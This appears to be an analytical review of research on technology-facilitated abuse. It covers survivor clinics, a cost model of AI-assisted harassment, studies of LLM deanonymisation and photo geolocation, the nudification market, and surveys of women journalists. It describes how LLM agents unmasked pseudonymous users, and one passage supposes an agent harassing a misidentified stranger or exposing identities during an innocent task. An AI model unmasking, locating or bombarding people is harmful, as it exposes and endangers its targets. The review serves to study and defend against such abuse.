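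The last step is a safety plan, which the client ideally makes with the professional who referred her. They consider what the abuser would learn from a change to her settings, what information he would lose, and how he would probably respond. If she decides to go ahead, she photographs the evidence and changes the settings herself. The consultants explain what each change would do but don't tell her to make it. Some clients waited. One wanted to change everything immediately and said she would call the police if he reacted, and the consultants respected her decision.

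### What the clinics find

Havron and colleagues found a possible security problem for 23 of the 44 clients. Fourteen had passwords that the abuser knew or could guess, and 12 had unknown devices listed on their accounts. Only three had possible spyware. Most clients had already left the abuser and replaced or reset their devices, which usually removes spyware. An abuser who has the password may also not need spyware. The scans flagged 79 apps, of which 18 were false alarms. The other 61 were dual-use apps, and the clients recognised all but one.

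These findings are possible explanations, not proof of how the abuser got the information. He could have read a survivor's email by guessing a weak password, for example, but he might have heard the same news from a mutual friend.

The consultants found nothing wrong for 19 clients, and many of them left visibly relieved. One client, living in a shelter, arrived with a tablet wrapped in tinfoil. Her abuser had bought it and set it up, and the scan showed that its restrictions had been removed, so she decided not to take it back to the shelter. Two other clients had worries that the consultants couldn't explain even after further research.

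Evidence that convinces a survivor may not convince the police or a court. One survivor had an order of protection, but the police were reluctant to file a report about messages from disguised numbers because she couldn't prove who had sent them. *Trauma-Informed Digital Evidence Collection* (Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes other difficulties. Evidence can disappear from platforms, a survivor may have to take hundreds of screenshots of things she would rather not see again, and judges may know little about technology or abuse. At least three apps that once helped survivors store evidence no longer work.

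Since a consultation already uncovers much of the evidence, Stephenson and colleagues built a tool, Sherloc, that turns the findings into a report. They interviewed 19 lawyers and other legal support providers and surveyed 12 judges, whose comments led them to make the reports easier to read. They then used Sherloc in three consultations at a clinic in Madison, Wisconsin. These went well, and the researchers concluded that they should remove technical details that didn't strengthen the report. Three cases are too few to show whether the tool helps survivors win protection orders.

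### Whom the clinics miss

The technology abuse clinics in New York and Seattle had together served nearly 700 survivors by January 2023, according to Ramjit's *Technology Abuse Clinics for Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (2023). Stephenson and colleagues know of only four such clinics, in New York, Washington State, Wisconsin and British Columbia. That is very little capacity for a kind of abuse that survivors and advocates describe as ubiquitous in daily life, according to *Survivor Perspectives on Interventions Aimed at Addressing Technology Facilitated Abuse* (Voth Schrag, Mecca-McClory and colleagues, 2026). *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) lists the main obstacles: clinics have few appointments, training experts is expensive, and people in rural areas live too far away.

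A pilot project in Germany let women's shelters consult outside IT specialists. Staff found this helpful when they suspected that an abuser was tracking or monitoring a resident, according to *Tech-facilitated intimate partner violence* (2026), a report by Frauenhauskoordinierung, the German association that coordinates women's shelters. But technical help did not always make women safer when it ignored the legal and psychological sides of the abuse. A phone that a father has given his child, for example, may also be a matter for the youth welfare office. The association wants a specialist in every shelter, regular training and more staff, but says that underfunded services can't meet even the existing need.

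*Brazilian Favela Women* (2021) argues that the usual remedies for technology abuse could harm women in Brazil's favelas, where partner violence and internet use are both common but few cases of technology abuse are reported. This conceptual paper proposes research questions and doesn't test a remedy. Its concern is still reasonable, because the New York method depends on a safe place to meet and a professional who can help if the abuser reacts violently.

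Even in New York, 43 of the 44 clients were women, and all but one had left the abuser. The sample largely misses women still under an abuser's physical control, who may need help most but could be put at risk by visiting the clinic. The clients had also come because they were worried about technology. The finding that about half had a security problem therefore doesn't show how common such problems are among survivors in general.

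The larger gap in the evidence is what happens to clients after a consultation. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering* credits the clinics with "proven efficacy", but the New York researchers didn't follow clients over time or compare them with survivors who had no consultation. They say that future studies should test whether consultations reduce unauthorised access to accounts. The centres' leaders hadn't told them of any client who suffered retaliation because of a consultation, but a client who was attacked afterwards might not have returned to report it.

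## What does generative AI make cheaper for a harasser?

The abusive partners that survivors in New York described rarely needed AI, because they already knew the password or had bought the phone. A stranger starts with much less access and has to find the target, make something that will hurt her, deliver it to her or to people whose opinion matters to her, and avoid punishment. Each step used to take time, skill or money, and generative AI has reduced these requirements much more for some steps than for others.

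Specialists in online abuse mostly agree that AI helps attackers. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six-hour workshops with 43 experts in child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism. The experts expected AI to help defenders too, but said that it lets attackers work faster, on a larger scale and with less skill. Workshops can't establish how much time, skill or money AI saves an attacker, so it helps to list what an attack requires.

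### A simple cost model

An attack pays when its value to the attacker exceeds what he spends on labour and tools, plus the punishment he can expect:

value > labour + tools + expected punishment

A harasser may gain money from an attack, but more often gains revenge, control or a critic's silence. Expected punishment is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. If an attacker would pay $500 to avoid a penalty and has a 1% chance of receiving it, his expected punishment is $5.

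The figures in this example are assumed. An attacker has ten hours to spare and values his time at $20 an hour. He needs two hours per target working by hand, or three minutes per target with AI tools, for which he pays $2.

| Assumed figures | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per target | $40 | $1 |
| Tools per target | $0 | $2 |
| Expected punishment per target | $5 | $5 |
| Total per target | $45 | $8 |
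| Targets in ten hours | 5 | 200 |

Someone who would get $20 worth of satisfaction from humiliating a reporter wouldn't do it if an attack cost $45, but would if it cost $8. Cheaper attacks therefore bring in people with weak motives, such as a reader annoyed by one article. An abusive former partner may value control over one woman at far more than $45, so he would have attacked her anyway, but the lower price lets him do it every day.

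In the model, punishment also seems to matter more when labour is cheap. Doubling the expected punishment raises the cost of the manual attack from $45 to $50, which few attackers would notice, but raises the cost of the AI attack from $8 to $13.

Real attackers don't make this calculation, and some act in a rage. Even so, cutting two hours of tedious work to three minutes leaves an angry person too little time to calm down. The model also assumes that the risk of punishment is the same for every target, although a man with 200 victims may be more likely to have one who goes to the police. Most importantly, it assumes that AI speeds up the whole attack, which the measurements don't support.

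### Finding a person behind a pseudonym

Many people who fear harassment post under a pseudonym. Deanonymisation means working out who is behind such an account. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that they could match supposedly anonymous film ratings, released by Netflix, to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Such attacks required expertise, purpose-built software and a lot of manual work, according to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026). An ordinary forum user was therefore fairly safe, because few people would put in that much effort to identify her.

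Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could identify people from their anonymous posts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their pages on LinkedIn, a careers site, so the researchers already knew who they were. They then summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps. The agent searched the web and compared the results with the summary.

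The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt took minutes and cost between $1 and $4, much cheaper than paying a human investigator for work that could take hours. Lermen and colleagues don't think the agent found anything a skilled investigator would have missed.

People who link a forum account to their CV aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say most pseudonymous accounts are much harder to identify. They also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, as far as the researchers could tell, and gave no name for the other 22. A dissident who carefully separates her accounts would probably be harder still to find, though nobody can measure this properly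 without exposing people who want to stay hidden.

Some attackers already know who the target is and want to find her other accounts, as when a stalker looks for a former partner who has closed her old profiles. Lermen and colleagues built a system that looks for such links by comparing large collections of profiles. When it matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn pages, it found 45% of the true pairs, and 99% of its matches were correct. An older method found 0.1%. When the system matched accounts belonging to the same person across different film forums on Reddit, it found only 2.8% at the same level of accuracy, because people reveal much less about themselves when they discuss films than when they discuss their work. A survivor who opens a new account may therefore be safer if she doesn't mention her job, her town or her hobbies, but avoiding those subjects also removes much of the reason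 for having the account.

### Finding a place in a photograph

In 2019 a stalker worked out where the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka lived from a reflection in her eyes in a photograph, which took unusual patience. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could locate people from everyday pictures. It compared 13 models with 268 people on 500 photographs taken in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. The people could search the internet but had little experience of locating photographs.

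The test counted an answer as precise if it fell within about 564 metres of the right place, the distance that California's privacy law uses. The people managed this for 6% of the photographs, OpenAI's GPT-5 for 17% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 20%. The models used clues such as house styles, plants, number plates, street signs and rubbish bins. Photographs that revealed the location only through a reflection were the hardest, and on average the models located fewer than 4% of them precisely.

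Removing the location data that a phone stores in a picture doesn't remove these clues. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) develops a defence using photographs from the same collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 45% of the unprotected photographs and the right street for 12%. Hiding the most obvious clue may not help much. In one example, Xu and colleagues erased a well-known shopfront from a street scene, and the model still reached the same answer from other details.

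*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a different collection, 4,536 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24% of them within a kilometre of where they were taken, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17%. The best specialised program placed 33%, but its database included other pictures by many of the same photographers. Without those pictures, it placed 12%. A general-purpose model is therefore now the better tool when the specialised program has no other pictures by the same photographer, and using it takes no training in geography.

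Even the best model was off by more than a kilometre three times out of four, and a location within a kilometre isn't an address. The risk depends on what else the attacker knows. A stranger may learn only which part of a city a reporter lives in. An abusive former partner may already know which two or three towns his victim could have moved to, so a single photograph of a playground, posted by a relative, could be enough to tell him which one. Someone who posts photographs regularly also gives an attacker many chances to locate them.

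### Making a fake sexual image

Generative AI has probably reduced the effort of making a fake sexual image of a chosen person more than that of any other part of an attack. Around 2020, the usual method was to put the target's face onto someone else's body with face-swapping software. This took considerable technical skill (Cui, Wu and Zhang, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026), and most of the people depicted were famous women. Today a user uploads one ordinary photograph to a website and gets a result in minutes. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 200 such services.

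*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) is the most recent survey of the market, published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and abuse. It found 181 websites that could turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual picture or video. Most give away one to five pictures to attract customers. After that, a picture bought with credits costs 10 to 50 cents, and subscriptions usually cost $10 to $20 a month. In the cost model, the tools for this step cost less than a dollar and the labour is a few clicks.

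The 181 sites together had about 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Some of these visitors probably wanted something other than sexual images, because the institute included face-swapping sites and general picture editors that fail to block such images. Someone who used three sites may also be counted three times. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* that ten leading nudification sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Both figures describe a large market, but neither measures how many people it has harmed.

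*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 nudification sites and found that 19 specialised in undressing women. Nine could place the person in a sexual scene, and only half stated that the user needed the pictured person's consent. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reported in 2025 that a growing number of services could also turn a single photograph into a short explicit video.

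Users can also get such pictures without paying anyone. On the "Adult Requests" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, people post a photograph and ask someone else to make the fake. The requester only has to write one post and pays nothing for the tools. Cui and colleagues collected posts from the board for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual pictures and videos of real people, 780 of them made by one user.

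About 56% of the items depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards targets whom users know personally. Part of the difference must come from the choice of website, since much of the earlier evidence came from MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities. The classifier used to sort the targets also mislabelled 12% of a test sample, and it counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity. Many journalists and activists would therefore be counted as celebrities, although they lack a film star's money and lawyers.

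Much of this trade depends on ordinary companies. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudification sites, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Ten of the most popular sites got 5.8 million visits in three months from social networks, led by YouTube and X, the institute found. Meta ran at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools in the autumn of 2025, by Indicator's count. Because the tools depend on these companies, outsiders have a way to make them harder to find. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of discussions on Reddit and elsewhere, found that mentions of the most popular app dwindled after a change in terms of service in October 2025. Users may have moved to another app, though, so the number of pictures may not have fallen.

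### Making messages and voices

Language models make it much less work to write a thousand different abusive messages that seem to come from different people. Copying one insult a thousand times was already easy. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a campaign of this kind that was partly aimed at a magazine. After Argentine police arrested Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged leader of a Russian cult, a group of ChatGPT users generated comments in Argentine Spanish defending him. Some comments accused the local edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had written about him, of failing at journalism. Fake accounts posted these accusations under the magazine's unrelated posts about music.

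The campaign's instructions told each fake account to post 20 times a day, and some of its prompts asked for text that complied with Meta's rules. Platforms already find harassment hard to detect. Kelley and colleagues explain that abusive messages vary too much for software to catch by matching copies of known material, so platforms mostly rely on programs that judge the wording and on user complaints. Polite accusations that break no rule can get past both, but a reporter who receives 300 of them may still feel surrounded.

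Generative AI also reduces the work of personalised phishing. A phishing message tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and it works better if it mentions her colleagues or latest project. A person used to have to research these details for each target. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, which Lermen and colleagues cite, AI agents gathered public information by themselves and produced comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets. People clicked on the resulting emails about as often as on emails written by human experts.

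OpenAI found a similar use outside the laboratory. Users who were probably in China uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and asked ChatGPT to write a flattering offer of paid consulting work based on it. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the users had sent the messages, and it saw no sign that anyone replied. Even with a well-written message, an attacker still needs a lookalike account or one stolen from a friend of the target.

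To clone someone's voice, an attacker needs a recording of it. Radio presenters and podcasters have published hours of their speech, and a former partner may have years of voice messages. Voice cloning isn't new, as the fake recording of Monika Todova dates from 2023. Impersonating someone on a live video call is also becoming possible for beginners. One of the users in the LinkedIn case, a self-described novice, asked ChatGPT how to install a program that swaps faces during a call. ChatGPT's answer came from the program's public instructions.

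A cloned voice usually has to convince someone, such as an editor, a bank or a frightened parent, and people who know the target can check by calling her back. A fake sexual image can harm its target even if nobody believes it is real, so improvements in realism matter less to a harasser than to a fraudster.

### Reaching people

An example in OpenAI's report suggests that AI can provide posts but not an audience. ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven posts from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

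OpenAI concludes that the size of an account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six posts are a small sample, the wording differed from post to post, and OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product wasn't decisive. But other operations in the same report fit this pattern. The pages that defended Rudnev typically had a few hundred followers, and most of their posts got fewer than ten reactions. They did better when regional news websites in Argentina published some of their articles, because those sites already had readers.

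Platforms also remove fake accounts, so an attacker has to open or buy replacements, and new accounts have no followers. A campaign linked to the Chinese police lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, according to its operator.

Any step that AI doesn't speed up limits the whole attack. Suppose that, of the two hours an attacker spends on each target without AI, 50 minutes go to finding her, 50 to making the material and 20 to delivering it. If AI cuts the first two steps to three minutes in total but doesn't speed up delivery, each target takes 23 minutes. In ten hours the attacker can then reach 26 people, compared with five without AI and 200 if the whole process took three minutes.

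A harasser needs thousands of readers to turn the public against a journalist, but can frighten her with a message that only she reads. A reply under her own post will usually reach her even if the sender has no followers. When Grok, the chatbot built into X, edited women's photographs on request, users asked for the edits in the comments beneath the pictures, where the women were likely to see them.

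This limit protects survivors of partner abuse the least. An abuser knows his victim's employer, her parents and the other families at the children's school. Sending a fake picture of her to five of them may do more damage than showing it to 150,000 strangers, and he doesn't need an online following to do it.

Julia Mengolini's attackers in Argentina had a different advantage, because the president posted about her. AI made the fake video easy to make, but it couldn't have provided his millions of followers. When a public figure amplifies an attack, everyone who joins in can reach a large audience.

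### Avoiding punishment

Anonymous harassment was hard to punish before generative AI, so AI had less room to make escaping punishment easier. Police often can't identify the person behind a throwaway account, or don't try. AI adds a new kind of evidence, the request that produced the fake, but whether anyone can see that request depends on the tool.

OpenAI could describe the Russian, Argentine and Chinese campaigns because their operators had typed their plans and drafts into ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosts. Using a well-run hosted service may therefore increase an attacker's risk of discovery. The makers of open-weight models get no such record. These models are also the main tools used on the 4chan board, where the Stable Diffusion family produced roughly 42% of the fake images and a model called Wan produced two-thirds of the videos. Making videos requires a more powerful computer than making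 still images, which keeps some users from doing it at home.

Nudification sites are hosted services too, but their operators have little reason to help investigators. Only two of the 163 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could open from the United Kingdom checked that users were adults. Some display payment card logos but then route the money through cryptocurrency. Others accept Telegram Stars, a currency users buy inside the messaging app, so customers never give the site a card number. One popular site recruits people to collect cash payments. The institute concludes that these arrangements make it harder for payment companies to identify and cut off such businesses.

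Several countries now have laws against making or sharing fake sexual images, but these laws don't always reach the people responsible. In Tech Policy Press' *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI Undressing Apps*, the study's author, Williams, calls consistent enforcement "nearly impossible" because the people who make the images are largely anonymous, the apps are scattered, and American law shields platforms from most liability for what users post.

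The expected punishment in the cost model is therefore low, and AI has probably lowered it somewhat further for anyone who avoids the big hosted services. An abusive former partner is an exception in that his victim usually knows who he is, and a court may already have ordered him to leave her alone. But she still has to prove that he made the picture, and a fake that anyone could have made from her public photographs is weaker evidence against him than a private photograph that only he had.

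### Agents that act alone

So far the attacker has used AI as a set of tools and directed each step himself. An agent could connect the steps and keep going without him. The deanonymisation agent already searched, compared and gave a name with no human help. Making the images can be automated too. Five of the 20 nudification sites that Gibson and colleagues studied sold access through a programming interface, which lets another program order pictures without anyone visiting the site.

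Fraudsters have gone further in combining the steps, and their methods would suit a harasser. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Advertisements led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them to Telegram, where human operators and automated messages continued the conversation. A person posing as a "mentor" then took over to demand money, with ChatGPT writing and translating the messages. The scammers' notes suggest that they dealt with hundreds of men at a time, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

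They used people where the conversation became difficult and where a mistake would lose money. Harassment has fewer such moments. A scammer needs the victim to trust him and pay, so one clumsy reply can ruin weeks of work. A harasser who only wants to upset someone loses nothing if one message in ten makes no sense. Full automation may therefore suit harassment better than fraud, even when models make frequent errors.

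An agent may also harass the wrong person. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested gave a wrong name in 25 of the 338 cases. A careful investigator would check the name before acting on it, but an agent told to find an anonymous critic and bombard him with messages might message a stranger instead. The stranger would have no idea why, and the agent's owner might never learn of the mistake.

An AI agent could harm someone without a hostile instruction. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* examines whether an agent might reveal who someone is as a by-product of an innocent task, such as analysing anonymous records. If that happens, there is no clear answer to the usual first question in a threat model, which is who wants to hurt this person. The cost model doesn't fit either, because nobody has weighed the value of the attack against the risk of punishment.

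Agents still face the limits on delivering harassment. They need accounts that platforms haven't removed, and they have no followers unless their owner does. They also can't install a tracker in a car or search a partner's handbag, which is why AI has changed little about the surveillance that survivors describe. Threatening someone at their door still requires a person, but an agent can find the address and publish it with a false accusation, and a single angry reader could then go there.

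## How common is AI-assisted harassment, and who has been hit?

Harassment has not necessarily become more common just because the tools are cheaper. Researchers have tried to find out by asking people in public life about their experiences, and press-freedom groups have collected cases.

The most detailed figures on journalists and activists come from a survey that UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, commissioned in late 2025. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller et al., 2025) covers online violence, the use of AI in it and the offline harm that follows. A second paper on the survey, with the same main title (Posetti, Williams et al., 2026), covers image-based abuse, illness, self-censorship and reports to the police.

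### The UN Women survey

The survey ran from 27 August to 13 November 2025 in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Men also answered it, but the two papers analyse only the answers of 641 women from 119 countries. Each woman could choose more than one profession, so a reporter who also campaigns appears in two columns of this table.

| Share of women reporting | Journalists and media workers | Activists and human rights defenders | Writers and other public communicators | All women |
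|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any online violence at work | 75% | 72% | 76% | 70% |
| AI-assisted online violence | 19% | 28% | 30% | 24% |
| Deepfakes or manipulated images | 5% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Personal images shared without consent | 9% | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Unwanted sexual advances by private message | 24% | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Offline attacks or harassment linked to online violence | 42% | 44% | 44% | 41% |
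| Diagnosis of or treatment for anxiety or depression | 25% | 26% | 39% | 24% |
| Diagnosis of or treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder | 13% | 15% | 22% | 13% |
| Self-censorship on social media | 45% | 43% | 50% | 41% |
| Self-censorship at work | 22% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| A report to the police | 22% | 30% | 26% | 25% |
| Legal action | 14% | 19% | 16% | 15% |

Writers and other public communicators, a group that includes influencers who focus on human rights, reported the highest rates of most kinds of harm. Only about 120 of them answered, so their 10% rate for deepfakes represents 12 women. In the other two groups, between 309 and 354 women answered each question. Journalists reported AI-assisted abuse less often than activists, but slightly more of them censored themselves on social media.

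The women themselves linked these illnesses to online violence. One journalist and community organiser wrote that she had resigned in December 2023 because she couldn't cope with the pressure, and that she was living on rice porridge. The papers don't compare women who faced AI-assisted abuse with women who faced other kinds, so they can't show whether AI makes the harm worse.

Only 10% of the women who went to the police, roughly 16 of 160, said the authorities had successfully brought charges. The police were reluctant or refused to investigate in 27% of these women's cases, and 24% of the women felt that officers blamed them, for example by asking what they had said to trigger the abuse. One activist in France had the support of a government minister, who said she had reported the campaign to the prosecutor. The activist also filed a detailed complaint, but the authorities dismissed it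 without an investigation.

### A quarter report AI, six per cent report deepfakes

*Nudification, 'synthetic' rape... online violence against female journalists is an escalating crisis* (Posetti and Williams, 2026), an article about the survey, reported that nearly a quarter of the women had experienced AI-assisted online violence and 6% had experienced deepfakes or other manipulated imagery. The first figure comes from a question asking women whether, to the best of their knowledge, AI had played any part in the abuse they had experienced. The second comes from a list of attacks on which they ticked those they had faced.

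About 133 women answered yes to the first question and about 38 ticked deepfakes or manipulated images, so at least 95 must have meant something else by AI-assisted abuse. They may have meant machine-written insults, a cloned voice, automated accounts or forged screenshots, but the papers don't break the answers down. The 38 may also include women whose pictures someone had altered by hand, because that option covered manipulated images of any kind.

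The quarter is 133 of the 558 women who answered the AI question. The news site Digital Watch, in *AI fuels online abuse of women in public life*, instead reported it as a share of women who had experienced online violence. That can't be quite right, because only about 450 women had experienced online violence at work, so the 558 must include some who hadn't. If all 133 were among those 450, the share of that group would be 30%. If the 83 women who skipped the question had no AI-assisted abuse to report, the share of all 641 women would be 21%.

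The police figures have a similar problem. The second paper describes them as the share, among women who had experienced online violence, who had gone to the police. But 348 of the 354 journalists answered that question, including many who had faced no online violence at work. Among journalists who had faced it, the share who went to the police was probably closer to 29% than 22%.

### Can the target tell that AI was involved?

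To answer the AI question, a woman has to know her attacker's methods, but she usually sees only the result. If a harasser uses a language model to write 300 different insults, the text may not show it. A reporter whose address appears online can't tell whether someone found it with an AI agent or in an old phone book. Posetti and colleagues list only three answers to the question (yes, no and prefer not to say), so a woman who didn't know had to guess or leave it blank.

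A woman may also mistakenly blame AI for a picture that someone made with ordinary editing software, or for a flood of similar comments that people were paid to write. Posetti and colleagues didn't examine the messages and images, so they couldn't check the answers.

The survey probably undercounts the use of AI to write text and to research a target's life, because these uses leave little trace. A woman can more easily recognise a sexual video of herself as fake, because she knows she never took part in it. The 6% figure is therefore more reliable than the quarter, although it covers only one kind of attack and includes images made without AI. The survey also closed shortly before some of the worst abuse, when users flooded X with pictures of women edited with Grok.

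### Who answered, and what changed after 2020

The researchers used purposive sampling, seeking out people with relevant experience instead of drawing names at random. They distributed the survey through UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and organisations that work on gender equality and journalists' safety, and asked recipients to pass it on. This kept out fake responses, and a random sample would have required a complete list of the world's activists, which does not exist. But women in touch with such organisations may be more likely than other women to have faced abuse.

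The survey also had 50 questions, and only 874 of the 1,588 people who gave valid responses answered all the key ones. The papers use only those 874 people's answers. People with painful experiences may have been more willing to finish, or may have found the questions too distressing. Like the interview studies of protective habits, the survey probably missed many women whom harassment had driven out of their work. Posetti and colleagues say the results can't be generalised, so the survey doesn't show that a quarter of women journalists and activists have faced AI-assisted abuse.

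Part of the survey repeats questions that women journalists answered in 2020 for a UNESCO study. Over the five years, the share who censored themselves on social media rose from 30% to 45%. Reports to the police rose from 11% to 22%, legal action from 8% to 14%, and offline harm linked to online violence from 20% to 42%. The share who had faced any online violence rose only slightly, from 73% to 75%.

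Posetti and colleagues found that the larger changes were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between two random samples from similar populations. Neither sample was random, though, and the test can't detect a difference in the kind of women who took part. The researchers invited 2020 participants who had agreed to help again, but most of the people compared were different. They also added the answer "prefer not to say" in 2025.

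The wording and recruitment method stayed similar enough to make the direction of change believable, particularly for offline harm, which doubled. The size of the change is less certain, and Posetti and colleagues suggest that growing awareness may explain part of the rise in police reports. The papers give no figure for AI-assisted abuse in 2020, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI or measure how much such abuse has increased. Posetti and Williams write that it was considered rare a few years ago, which is plausible.

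### Counts of known cases

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries as targets of deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* describes scams that exploit a familiar face as the most common kind. Attackers made only some of the deepfakes to humiliate or frighten the journalist, so the figure isn't a count of harassment victims. One disinformation video on Facebook, from September 2025, made the Portuguese presenter Pedro Benevides appear to accuse his government of conspiring with drug companies during the pandemic.

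A scam can still lead to harassment. RSF reports that journalists often learn about a fake advertisement from angry strangers who have lost money. One journalist may also be the subject of hundreds of fakes at the same time but is counted only once.

Women account for 74% of the cases, according to *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. An AI program wrote the entry's summary, so the figure needs checking against RSF's own analysis. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that women journalists face three times the risk men do, because nobody knows how many men and women in the 27 countries do the kind of work that attracts deepfakes.

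Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists' safety and press freedom* counts 58 incidents involving AI between 2022 and 2026 in Mapping Media Freedom, a European database of attacks on the press. Seventeen were scams and 16 were part of Russian disinformation. Only five involved sexual deepfakes, and another five were political attacks on a particular journalist.

One of the five political cases involves the Serbian journalist Dinko Gruhonjić. In 2024 someone altered a video to make him appear to say he was glad to share a first name with a notorious war criminal. Legitimate news outlets also spread the video. Gruhonjić received death threats, and nationalist politicians and activists accused him of treason. A single clip had this effect because some people already wanted a reason to attack him.

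A case appears in a count only if the target discovers the fake, realises that AI made it and tells an organisation that keeps a list. Each condition excludes some victims. A woman who finds a sexual video of herself on an obscure website has good reason not to draw attention to it. A freelancer may not know that such lists exist. Monitors are much more likely to know about victims who are well known or who tell their story publicly, like Julia Mengolini or the Australian activist Caitlin Roper.

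Other evidence suggests that RSF's database misses many cases. When Free Press Unlimited searched the web for explicit deepfakes of Dutch women, it easily found thirteen victims, three of them journalists. Those three equal more than half the sexual cases the database lists for all of Europe over more than four years. In the UN Women survey, 16 of the 353 women journalists who answered had been the target of deepfakes or manipulated images, while RSF found 100 journalists of either sex worldwide. The survey set no time limit and included images altered by hand, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

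Monitors of other kinds of abuse also miss many cases. Media Freedom Rapid Response (MFRR), a European monitoring project, recorded 52 cases of gender-based violence against women in the media in 2026, 71% of them online, according to its report *Violence is not part of the job* (2026). The count covered EU countries and candidates for membership, and MFRR said that many women never report an incident. A rise in such a count could therefore reflect more attacks, more reporting or more staff recording cases.

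Estimates of the total number of deepfakes online are very large, but they don't show how many people are targeted, since one celebrity may appear in thousands of them. Free Press Unlimited cites an estimate of 500,000 deepfakes online in 2023 and a forecast of 8 million by 2025, though the 2025 figure is not a measurement. It also says that 96% to 98% of all deepfakes are sexual images made without consent.

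Researchers can also search systematically for fakes of everyone in a group. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for fakes of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found that one in 14 of the women was depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. This method doesn't rely on people reporting fakes, but it can't find a picture that an attacker sent privately.

### China's "cyber special operations"

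Investigators sometimes learn about AI-assisted harassment from the attacker. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about "cyber special operations", a campaign to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

The status reports describe a large organisation, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. The operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and claimed to have published millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones. The user referred to more than 100 tactics.

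Several tactics used a platform's own rules against the target. According to the user, operators posted abuse under the tweets of the dissident Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his. In late November 2025, OpenAI found that X had restricted his real account and that a search for his name returned impostors instead. It couldn't confirm that the false complaints had caused the restriction. In other cases, operators supported false reports with fake screenshots generated by AI.

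According to the status reports, some operators also posed as US immigration officers and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Others forged documents from a US county court and sent them to a platform, hoping it would remove a dissident's account. A Chinese security official wrote that nobody had completed this attempt but that it showed potential.

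Other attacks were aimed at the target's reputation and family. Operators created a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had independently reported that such material spread in August 2023. A website published private details of more than 20 dissidents. In China, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if local people had put them up.

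AI seems to have contributed much less to this than people did. ChatGPT mainly improved the wording of internal reports. The user claimed that the teams also used AI to monitor and profile people, translate and write posts, mostly with open-weight models, including some from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and the public posts it traced didn't appear to come from its own models. Many of the tactics were also familiar. In 2023 US prosecutors accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents with fake accounts, breaking into their livestreams and doxxing one of them.

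A government that pays hundreds of operators can already afford harassment without AI. AI may let the same staff cover more targets and languages, but OpenAI's report doesn't measure this effect.

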